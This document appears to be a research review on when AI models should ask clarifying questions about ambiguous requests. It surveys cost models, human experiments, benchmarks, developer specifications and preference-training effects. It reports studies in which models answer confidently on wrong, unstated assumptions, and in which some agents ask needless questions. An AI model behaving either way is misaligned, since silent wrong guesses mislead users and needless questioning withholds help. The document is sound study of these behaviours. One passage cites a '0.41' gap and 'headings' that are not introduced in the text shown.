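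The main results also omit stated confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length. A low sycophancy score does not indicate whether the models still agree with users who are right, and Fein and colleagues were unable to preserve that agreement. Testing the trained models on questions with known answers, where users sometimes suggest the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, would provide both missing measurements.

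## When is a clarifying question the better reply?

A clarifying question delays the answer and takes the user some effort. It is worth asking only if the user's response is likely to change the answer and a wrong guess would do more harm than the delay.

### What makes a request ambiguous

A request is ambiguous if it has more than one plausible reading or lacks a detail that the right answer depends on. The table shows four ways this can happen. The first two examples are adapted from *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), and the last from *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026).

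| Source of ambiguity | Request | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| A word with more than one sense | "List the senior employees" | The oldest, the highest-ranking or the longest-serving |
| An unclear referent | "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" | Cristiano Ronaldo of Portugal, or Ronaldo Nazário of Brazil |
| A missing constraint | "How long should I boil an egg?" | With a soft yolk or a hard one |
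| An unstated purpose | "Find me some articles about tennis" | To follow the professional tour, or to play better |

Whether a request is ambiguous can depend on what the user has said before. Someone who asks about Ronaldo after discussing the 2002 World Cup final almost certainly means the Brazilian, who scored both goals in it. Someone who asks how to boil an egg, and mentioned last week that they like runny yolks, probably wants it soft-boiled. A model may have to ask if it sees only the latest request, but not if it has access to those earlier messages.

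Users don't always know what they mean. Holter and colleagues studied subjective descriptions such as "originality", which in an essay could mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. They note that people may realise which distinctions matter to them only after seeing how a system has applied their description. In such cases, a rough first attempt may clarify the request better than a question would.

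### Five ways to reply

| Reply | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Would you like a soft or a hard yolk?" | The user has to reply before getting any help |
| Answer the likeliest reading | "Eleven minutes." | The user may not notice that the model guessed |
| Answer and state the assumption | "Eleven minutes, assuming you want a hard yolk." | The user has to write again if the assumption is wrong |
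| Cover several readings | "Six minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a hard one." | The answer gets long if there are many readings |
| Decline | "I can't answer that without more information." | The user gets nothing |

Covering both readings of the egg question takes only a few extra words, so there is little reason to ask. The choice is harder when each reading needs a long answer, or when the model is acting rather than giving information, since a kitchen robot with one egg can boil it only one way.

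### When asking pays

Suppose the likeliest reading has probability p, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering the likeliest reading is then worth p on average. If a question costs k and the user's response always leads to the right answer, asking is worth 1 − k. Asking is therefore better when

k < 1 − p

With k = 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. The model should ask when p is 0.6, because answering is worth only 0.6, but answer when p is 0.95.

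This changes if a wrong guess does harm. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. If a mistake costs a further h, answering is worth p − h(1 − p), and asking is better when

k < (1 − p)(1 + h)

With h = 4, acting on a reading that is 95% likely is worth only 0.75, so the model should still ask.

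Two other replies can be better than asking. Covering every reading is worth 1 − c, where c is the value lost by making the answer longer, so it is better than asking when c is smaller than k. The model can also state its assumption and let the user correct it if it is wrong. If r is the value lost when the user has to make a correction, this reply is worth 1 − r(1 − p), ignoring the few extra words.

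The table compares these options for four requests, with k = 0.1 throughout. The values of r and c are also invented. For the short questions, r is 0.2 and c is 0.05. For the report, both are 0.5, because the user has to read much of it to spot a wrong assumption and the model would have to write it twice to cover both readings.

| Request | p | Ask | Answer without comment | State the assumption | Cover every reading |
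|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, two likely readings | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.92 | **0.95** |
| Short question, one obvious reading | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | **0.99** | 0.95 |
| Long report, two likely readings | 0.6 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Deleting files, one obvious reading | 0.95 | **0.90** | 0.75 | 0.75 | Impossible |

Asking is best for the report and the files, where a mistake takes a lot of work to correct or can't be undone. Declining is worth 0, so with h = 4 it is better than guessing only when p is below 0.8. Asking is still better than declining if someone is there to answer.

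The calculation overstates the value of asking, because it assumes that the user always responds and that the model asks about the right detail. If one user in five gives up instead of responding, the value of asking falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The model also has to estimate p, and it may assign a high probability to the wrong reading.

### How people weigh uncertainty against cost

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people reason in a similar way. In their first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one kind. Participants could list all the drinks, only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or they could ask what the customer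 wanted.

When there were eight drinks, uncertainty about the customer multiplied the odds of asking by about five. With four, it made no clear difference to how often people asked, and they more often listed all the drinks instead.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available answer is, on average, than the answer one would give with full information. In their model, the right short list is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and the full list 1 − c, so the formula simplifies to

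expected regret = the smaller of 1 − p and c

People become more likely to ask as expected regret rises. In the fit to the data, people were as likely to ask as not when expected regret was 0.18. This is a softer version of the rule above, in which a question has to be less of a burden than both a probable mistake and a long answer. The table uses the average fitted values.

| Situation | Chance that the best short list is wrong | Cost of listing everything | Expected regret |
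|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, customer's wishes unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Eight drinks, wishes fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Four drinks, wishes unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Four drinks, wishes fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With four drinks, the penalty for listing them all is so small that uncertainty doesn't affect expected regret. The model predicted choices it had not been fitted to better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or the penalty for the full list.

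The second experiment was about actions. About 120 people rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. The rating for asking which cabinet was about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale with two cabinets than with one, but adding a third cabinet did not raise it further. The simple rule predicts this, since with k = 0.1 asking is worthwhile whether the chance of opening the right cabinet is a half or a third.

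When a mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking rose by only about 4 points, less than the rule might suggest.

Neither experiment varied the drawbacks of asking, which Tsvilodub and colleagues say could include looking incompetent to a superior. Participants were deciding whether to ask a question, so the results also don't show how people feel about being asked one.

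### Do users want to be asked?

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) reports a small preference test in which three people judged each of 100 ambiguous factual questions, such as "Who is Catch Me If You Can based on?" They could choose to see answers to every reading at once, or to answer a clarifying question first ("Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?") and then see one answer.

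At least two of the three judges preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full set of answers in 33, with no majority in the other 8. All three preferred the question in 23 cases and the full set in only 5, and those 5 had at most three readings each. This fits the bar experiment, where people were less inclined to list everything when there were more drinks. Judges who preferred the question described it as concise and easy to use, while those who preferred the full set found it more specific and clearer.

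The test didn't include a single direct answer as an option, so it doesn't show that people prefer a question to one. In the notation above, it suggests that k is often smaller than c, but not that k is smaller than 1 − p. The judges also hadn't asked the original questions, so they weren't waiting for an answer they needed. And the clarifying questions listed the possible readings, which makes them easier to answer than "What do you mean?"

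A better test would let people ask about things they want to know and randomly give some of them a direct answer and others a clarifying question. Their satisfaction at the end of the conversation would reflect both the annoyance of being asked and the benefit of a more suitable answer.

### Counting wrong assumptions and needless questions

Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft instead measured what can go wrong during a conversation. They used a simulated user, a program with a hidden list of details that specify what the user wants. The model has up to ten turns, and in each it can answer or ask a question. If its answer conflicts with the list, the simulated user corrects it. If the model asks about a detail on the list, the simulated user provides that detail. If it asks about anything else, the simulated user tells it to use its best judgement.

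The researchers count three signs of likely dissatisfaction: incorrect assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. Suppose a user asks how many goals Ronaldo scored, meaning the Brazilian Ronaldo and only his goals for the national team. Answering with Cristiano Ronaldo's total for club and country counts as two incorrect assumptions. Asking which Ronaldo the user means is not counted the first time, but asking again counts as a repeated question. Asking whether the user would like a table counts as an irrelevant question.

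Irrelevant questions count for more as the conversation goes on. Each adds

1 / N^(1 − share of details already settled)

where N is the number of possible readings. With two players and two kinds of total, there are four readings, so an irrelevant question counts as a quarter at the start, a half once the player is settled, and one when both details are settled. The idea is to give models some freedom to explore while the request is still unclear.

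The researchers tested GPT-5.4 with different instructions on factual questions, database queries and requests for charts. The first three columns of results are averages per conversation for the factual questions, and the last three show the share of conversations with none of the three errors.

| Instructions | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Error-free, factual | Error-free, database | Error-free, charts |
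|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| Prompt tuned on the three errors | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Telling the model to ask whenever a request was ambiguous cut incorrect assumptions on factual questions by about two thirds, but made conversations more than twice as long. In some, the model kept asking about finer and finer distinctions within a point the user had already settled. The same instruction helped with charts, probably because a table of data limits what can be unclear.

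To write the tuned prompt, the researchers had a coding agent look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. The tuned prompt produced the most error-free conversations on all three tasks, but the 600 conversations came from the same benchmarks, so the result may be overstated. The researchers also tried having the model generate eight interpretations and ask only if these varied enough, which is one way to estimate p, but this hardly changed the results.

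Dutta and colleagues describe the tuned prompt as the best balance between the three errors, but much of the improvement comes from replacing some incorrect assumptions with irrelevant questions, and only users can say whether that is better. On factual questions, the sum of the three error averages barely changed, from 0.95 without instructions to 0.94 with the tuned prompt.

The scoring also favours asking in two ways. It doesn't penalise relevant questions, so a model could get a perfect score by asking one about every ambiguous request, however obvious the most likely reading was. The benchmark also tests every reading of a request once, as if all were equally likely. The 1,142 factual questions have 3,649 readings, so a model that always gave the right answer to one reading of each question would be error-free 31% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.4 without instructions. The same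 behaviour would do better with real users, who usually mean the most likely reading. The researchers acknowledge that a simulated user may not capture how dissatisfied a real one would be.

### What developers' written rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec has long recommended both assuming and asking. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the defaults in the February 2025 version, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Under the October 2025 version, which contains the desktop example, models should consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants.

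OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Several examples from the document concern when to assume and when to ask:

- When a user is comparing job offers, the model can rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports this one).
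- When a user wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group they have discussed before, the model should use the restaurants' names from memory instead of asking which company they mean. This example and the next two come from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.
- A user who has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once, then place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all.
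- Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose specific limits, including a maximum budget of $4,000.

The examples are easy cases, and they broadly fit the calculation above. The model states its assumption when the user can easily correct it, doesn't ask when the context makes the request clear, and checks before spending a lot of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also considers the new version similar to the old one in practice. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the document (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

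*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, except where mistakes are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. It distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions. It also rejects a "refuse-if-in-doubt" approach. These principles count against reading a request too literally or declining it just because it is unclear, but they don't by themselves settle how likely an interpretation has to be before Claude should act on it without asking.

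## How often do models ask about ambiguous requests?

Models rarely ask clarifying questions unless someone tells them they can. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, report that over half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant lacked critical information, and that models asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases. They don't explain how they decided which queries lacked critical information. Their detailed asking rates come from VagueBench, a benchmark built from 250 complete queries that they deliberately made vague.

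### Taking information out of real queries

To build VagueBench, the researchers started with about 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant and kept the 5% that were self-contained and detailed. Language models listed the task and details in each query, then wrote two vaguer versions of it, so the researchers knew what each vague version lacked.

| Version | Example | Information left, on average |
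|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" | 100% |
| Task unclear | "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | 77% |
| Task and details unclear | "Help me work on this article" | 19% |

They tested seven models, with no instruction except that the model was a helpful assistant.

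| Model | Asks when the task is unclear | Asks when task and details are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models have no consistent advantage. Among the four open models, the larger ones asked slightly more often, but 3.6% of 250 queries is nine questions and 1.2% is three, too few to confirm a trend. The largest open model answered at least 96% of the time.

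These rates count only replies that ask instead of answering, so an answer with a follow-up question counts as an answer. For example, one vague query in the benchmark is "Palo Alto Japanese food", from a user who wants a restaurant for a business dinner at about $120 a head, preferably with a private room. A model could sensibly list restaurants at several prices and then ask about the occasion, but that reply would count as a failure to ask.

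The human comparison has a similar weakness. Two graduate students judged that 96% to 100% of a sample of vague queries called for a clarifying question, but they saw the complete query beside the vague one, so they knew what was missing. They could also choose only between asking and answering. Their judgements confirm that the vague versions lack useful information, but don't show how often a person would ask after reading only "Palo Alto Japanese food".

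Answers to the vague queries were worse than answers to the complete ones. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it covered what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions. Qwen3.5 27B averaged 0.58 on the complete queries, 0.49 when the task was unclear, and 0.38 when the details were also missing.

### Do models fail to notice, or fail to act?

A model might answer an ambiguous question because it doesn't detect the ambiguity, or because it detects it and answers anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people marked the questions that have several readings. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

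Ten models received each question twice. In one test, the model had to say whether the question was ambiguous and why. In the other, it only had to answer, and GPT-5 nano checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. Clarifying questions that came with an answer also counted. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions |
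|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 called three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked about only 0.3% of them. Su and Cardie see this as evidence that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. That evidence is weakened by the results in the middle column, where GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B used the label almost equally often for both kinds, so its 69.7% reflects hardly any ability to tell them apart. The instructions may have encouraged models to call clear questions ambiguous by defining the term broadly, for instance to include any question that could refer to different entities or periods.

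GPT-4 rarely noticed ambiguity even when told to look for it. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could distinguish the two kinds of question to some extent (the first two columns differ by about 24 points), but this ability had almost no effect on what they did when answering.

The models asked for clarification even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking about 2.3% of ambiguous questions to asking about 0.3%. GPT-4o also became less likely to call a question ambiguous, whether or not it was. A passage containing one plausible answer may make a question look answerable without clarifying what it means.

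The possible error in the asking rates is larger than the rates themselves. GPT-5 nano labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% should therefore have been labelled plain answers, but only 91.7% were. Even if all the unexplained responses contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than 8% of the time, so the main finding still holds.

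Most of these models date from 2023 or 2024, but newer ones behave similarly on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, while GLM-5, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 3 27B did so on roughly 1%.

They also tested the effect of telling Qwen3.5 27B that it could ask the user a question when it thought this was necessary. Its asking rate rose from 2.0% to 47.2% on the vaguest queries, and from 1.6% to 38.4% when only the task was unclear. They take the increase as a sign of a suppressed ability. But the model also asked questions on 42.8% of the complete queries, so permission made it more willing to ask without making it much better at recognising when a question was needed.

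### The cost of answering anyway

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how missing information affects factual answers. They took 142 questions from quizzes and exams and removed the main subject of each. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the same answer still counted as correct. Five open models answered both versions, giving 710 responses per version.

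| Result | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarifying question or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The share of wrong answers hardly changed, which might suggest that the models asked whenever they would otherwise have made a new mistake. The paper's counts show that they didn't. It's possible to work out roughly what happened to each model's result when the subject disappeared:

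| Result with the full question | Still or newly correct | Still or newly wrong | Asked or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (425 responses) | about 206 | 97 | about 122 |
| Wrong (273 responses) | 20 | about 146 | about 107 |

Removing the subject turned 97 correct answers into wrong ones. The total number of wrong answers stayed level because about 107 earlier mistakes became clarifying questions or refusals and another 20 became correct answers. Among the questions the models answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Another 206 answers stayed correct, partly through luck and partly because some shortened questions still pointed to the right answer.

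A user would have had little warning that an answer was wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers to the shortened questions contained no hedge, compared with 78% of the wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to shortened questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The researchers' instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged such statements.

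Two of the study's authors scored the responses. They agreed closely with each other, but both marked most requests for the missing information as wrong answers, although the scoring rules required them to treat such requests separately. A later check, done with help from an AI model, moved 238 responses to shortened questions into the "no answer" group. That group has only 239 responses, so almost every clarifying question in the study had first been counted as an answer.

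### Long tasks, where some models ask too much

Agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools, ask far more often. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by taking tasks from three existing benchmarks and deleting one or two details from each, such as the calculation to perform on a payroll file. Repeated trials showed which missing details caused agents to fail every time, which made the results vary, and which agents could reliably work around.

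The agents had a tool for asking questions. A simulated user answered questions about the deleted details and told the agent to use its judgement about everything else. The table shows the share of attempts in which each agent asked at least once.

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not given |
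| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking was often helpful. GPT-5.2 solved 42% of the tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts without the question tool, and 74% with it. On code repair, the model improved from 69% to 91%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the coding tasks with or without the tool. It may have needed fewer questions because an agent can look in the code for details missing from the request. It solved 45% of the tasks classed as ones that agents always failed without the missing detail, so it either found the detail or guessed well.

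Pu and colleagues had an LLM judge review the attempts in which the agent asked at least one question. The judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models. It found that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in 27%.

The evidence that GPT-5.2 asks too much is fairly good. In a separate analysis of the office tasks, it asked in 74% of attempts when the missing detail was essential, but also in 58% when agents could reliably manage without it. (The overall rate in that analysis is 73%, not the 87% in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

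The figures for asking too little are less informative. The two Claude models scored 25% and GPT-5.2 21%, so the Gemini models don't stand out much. The judge also assessed only attempts that included a question, so Gemini 3 Flash's 31% excludes all 300 of its coding attempts, in which it asked nothing. Its true rate of asking too little could be much higher.

Agents also ask more or fewer questions depending on what they are told about the user. In 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions by default. It asked 266 when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The questions improved its progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. One or two sentences of instruction can therefore double the number of questions,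 so an asking rate is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions.

### Scoring the whole conversation

Asking rates don't show whether the questions were any good. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduce RegretBench, which scores whether a model finds out what the user means and stops asking once it has. Each item is an ambiguous question with a list of possible meanings. A simulated user has one of these in mind, and the tested model can ask up to five questions before answering. Its reward is

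reward = (1 for the right meaning, 0 for a wrong one) − cost of the text it writes − penalties

The penalties cover questions that don't help to separate the possible meanings, questions about something already settled, and failing to answer within the limit. The researchers then compare the model with a reference program that knows the possible meanings and which questions would distinguish them:

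regret = reference program's reward − model's reward

normalised regret = regret / (reference program's reward − reward for the best immediate answer)

A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the reference program, and 1 means it did no better than if it had answered at once. A value of 2 would mean the model lost as much by asking as a perfect series of questions could have gained. The table shows results for five of the models on factual questions.

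| Model | Finds the right meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Asking questions clearly helped. The model K2-V2 asked almost none and found the right meaning only 39% of the time. But GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were about equally successful, even though Scout asked nearly twice as many questions. By this measure, Scout did almost no better by asking questions than it would have by answering immediately.

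The reward partly measures wordiness, though. K2-Think V2 asked about twice as many questions as Llama 4 Scout, but its deduction for text cost was 21 times as large, which accounts for nearly all of its very low score. A user might not mind a model that writes a lot before asking a short question. The reference program almost always finds the right meaning with almost no such deduction, so about a third of GPT-4.1's regret comes from the text it has to write. For five of the 16 model settings in the main results, the reward also differs from the success rate minus the published cost and penalty. The difference is about half a point in one setting but small for K2-Think V2, which is also among the five.

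Models asked more questions when the user was less helpful. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 1.6 questions with a cooperative user and 2.5 with one who sometimes gave contradictory replies, while its success rate stayed at about 77%. Qwen 3.5 Flash's average rose from 1.1 to 2.3 questions, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%.

The benchmark also includes product searches, where a request may fit several products and the model has to work out which one the user wants. Of the three models Ta and colleagues report on for these searches, Llama 4 Maverick did best, with a normalised regret of 0.99, so its questions were barely worth asking. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2.01.

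### Why the rates differ so much

The five studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Requests | Told it can ask? | What counts as asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Real queries with information removed | No | A question instead of an answer | 1–11% |
| Su and Cardie | Ambiguous search questions | No | Any clarifying question | 0–5% |
| Sadi and colleagues | Quiz and exam questions without their subject | No | A question or refusal instead of an answer | 32–36% |
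| Pu and colleagues | Long tasks with details removed | Yes | At least one question during an attempt | 0–97% |
| Ta and colleagues | Ambiguous questions from existing datasets | Yes | Number of questions in the conversation | 0–4 questions |

Differences between models can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because a few models appear in more than one study. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie gave it, but averaged more than one question per conversation in RegretBench. RegretBench explicitly gives models the option to ask, and it excludes questions that have one dominant reading or whose wording doesn't reveal the ambiguity. Both choices should lead models to ask more often. Permission to ask had a large effect on Qwen3.5 27B, which suggests that having the option matters a great deal.

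Sadi and colleagues didn't tell the models they could ask, so permission can't explain the 32% to 36% they found. GPT-oss-120B asked or declined to answer for 31.7% of their shortened questions but asked about only 3.6% of the vaguest VagueBench queries. Gemma 3 27B went from 33.1% on the shortened questions to about 1% on AmbigQA. The most likely reason is that missing information is more obvious in the shortened questions. "Of which tribe was this chief?" refers to someone the user never named, so there is nothing to base an answer on. "Who played Annie?" looks like a normal question, and a model can answer it without detecting that there are three films. If this is right, models ask mainly when a request is obviously incomplete, and seldom when it has a plausible reading that may be wrong.

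Whether the requests were real or written for the test seems to matter less. VagueBench and AmbigQA both start from real queries, but Zhang and colleagues deleted information that the original users chose to include. People who leave out their budget may not have one in mind, in which case asking about it would waste their time.

None of the five studies tested models with real people waiting for an answer. Any replies to the models' questions came from another language model, which usually had the missing detail and gave it readily. This probably has little effect on how often models ask, but it makes asking look more useful than it would be with real users.

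## Does preference training teach models to answer instead of asking?

Raters usually see only the next reply, so a direct answer looks finished, while a clarifying question hasn't given the user anything yet. If raters prefer direct answers for this reason, preference training will teach models to guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that preference training teaches models to answer instead of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer the same explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* and call it speculation. Su and Cardie also blame current reward signals for models answering questions they have called ambiguous, but they didn't vary the reward to test this. For the explanation to hold, raters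 have to prefer answers over clarifying questions, reward models have to learn this preference, and training has to make models ask less.

### How ten raters can pick the wrong reply

Suppose ten raters judge two responses to "How long should I boil an egg?" Six of them want a hard yolk and four want a soft one. Response A is "Eleven minutes" and response B is "Would you like a hard or a soft yolk?" If each rater votes for the response that serves them better, the six choose A and the four choose B. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice records A as the better response.

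But A gives four people the wrong time, whereas B would let the model give all ten the right one. If we again subtract 0.1 for a question, A is worth 0.6 on average and B is worth 0.9. The vote doesn't reflect this because it leaves out how much each person gains or loses. Each of the six loses only 0.1 if the model asks, while each of the four loses 0.9 if it doesn't.

With voters like these, the direct answer wins whenever more than half of them share the most likely interpretation of the request. But asking is the better reply until that share reaches 90%, so the majority label is wrong for every request where the share is between 50% and 90%.

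Showing the raters the rest of the conversation wouldn't change this result, because the six raters would still prefer the reply that gets them to the same answer sooner. Zhang, Knox and Choi therefore combine their proposed double-turn labels with a different way of counting, ranking each reply by the share of people who end up with the right answer.

Real votes may be more lopsided than six to four. Raters often judge other people's requests, so they have no particular egg in mind and may not notice the second reading. All ten might then vote for A. Guidelines can reduce this effect, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines allow raters to assume the conversation will continue.

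Herlihy and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two objectives. U stands for how useful the user finds the result:

what single-turn labels capture: average U(goal, request, next reply), over the goals that raters imagine

what a chatbot should maximise: average U(goal, whole conversation), over the goals that users have

The two differ in how much of the conversation counts and whose goals count. In the paper, a language model classified over 23% of 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, as lacking something essential to a good answer. GPT-4 mostly answered directly, however much was missing. This fits the paper's conjecture, but the paper didn't compare GPT-4 with a version trained on different labels.

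### From the vote to the trained model

If the reward model trains on all ten egg labels, it learns the same 0.41-point gap as for any 60:40 split. As with headings, this small gap can have a large effect when β is 0.05, and a model that used to ask half the time would almost never ask. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the gap can grow beyond 0.41.

That balance at 0.41 applies to pairs in the training data. For a new pair, the reward model has to predict from the text that people will disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models can do this, using pairs from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. About a fifth of the disagreements it examined involved a prompt with more than one valid reading. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a type of database server. One response described the database's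 strengths in the first person, and the other imitated its command line.

One reward model, trained on the combined 1-to-5 scores from HelpSteer2, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the winner. The average gap was 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters considered the responses equal. The gap for strong disagreement was therefore closer to the gap for a clear win than to the gap for a tie.

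Training Bradley–Terry reward models on every rater's label didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores could identify the pairs that divided people. The AUC was 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance. Reward models designed to predict a spread of opinions did somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.65. These tests cover disagreements of every kind, so they don't show how the models score clarifying questions.

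### Do raters favour answers over questions?

The preference data that Movva and colleagues analysed contain several features related to asking. The win-rate changes again hold length constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 | 10% |
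| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving information or advice | +3 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification when the question is unclear | 0 | 13% |
| LMArena | Answers immediately, without clarifying questions | −3 | 25% |
| LMArena | Clarifying questions, context or caveats before answering | −4 | 11% |
| PRISM | Follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 | 27% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
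| Reddit | No follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| Tülu 3 | Asks for clarification when something is missing or unclear | +4 | 11% |

The first row supports the hypothesis best. In HH-RLHF, a response that gives direct advice beats one that asks a question about 53.5% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this margin would score direct advice only 0.14 points higher, but training to the optimum with a β of 0.05 would still cut a model's asking rate from 50% to about 6%.

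Movva and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as showing a consistent preference against uncertainty or clarifying questions, but their appendix doesn't support this for questions. In one feature, responses that asked for clarification instead of giving advice did slightly better than the responses they were compared with, and asking when the request was unclear made no difference. Raters may mainly have disliked vague questions. Responses with specific details, including targeted clarifying questions, had a change of +6, and those that asked the user "why" had a change of +4.

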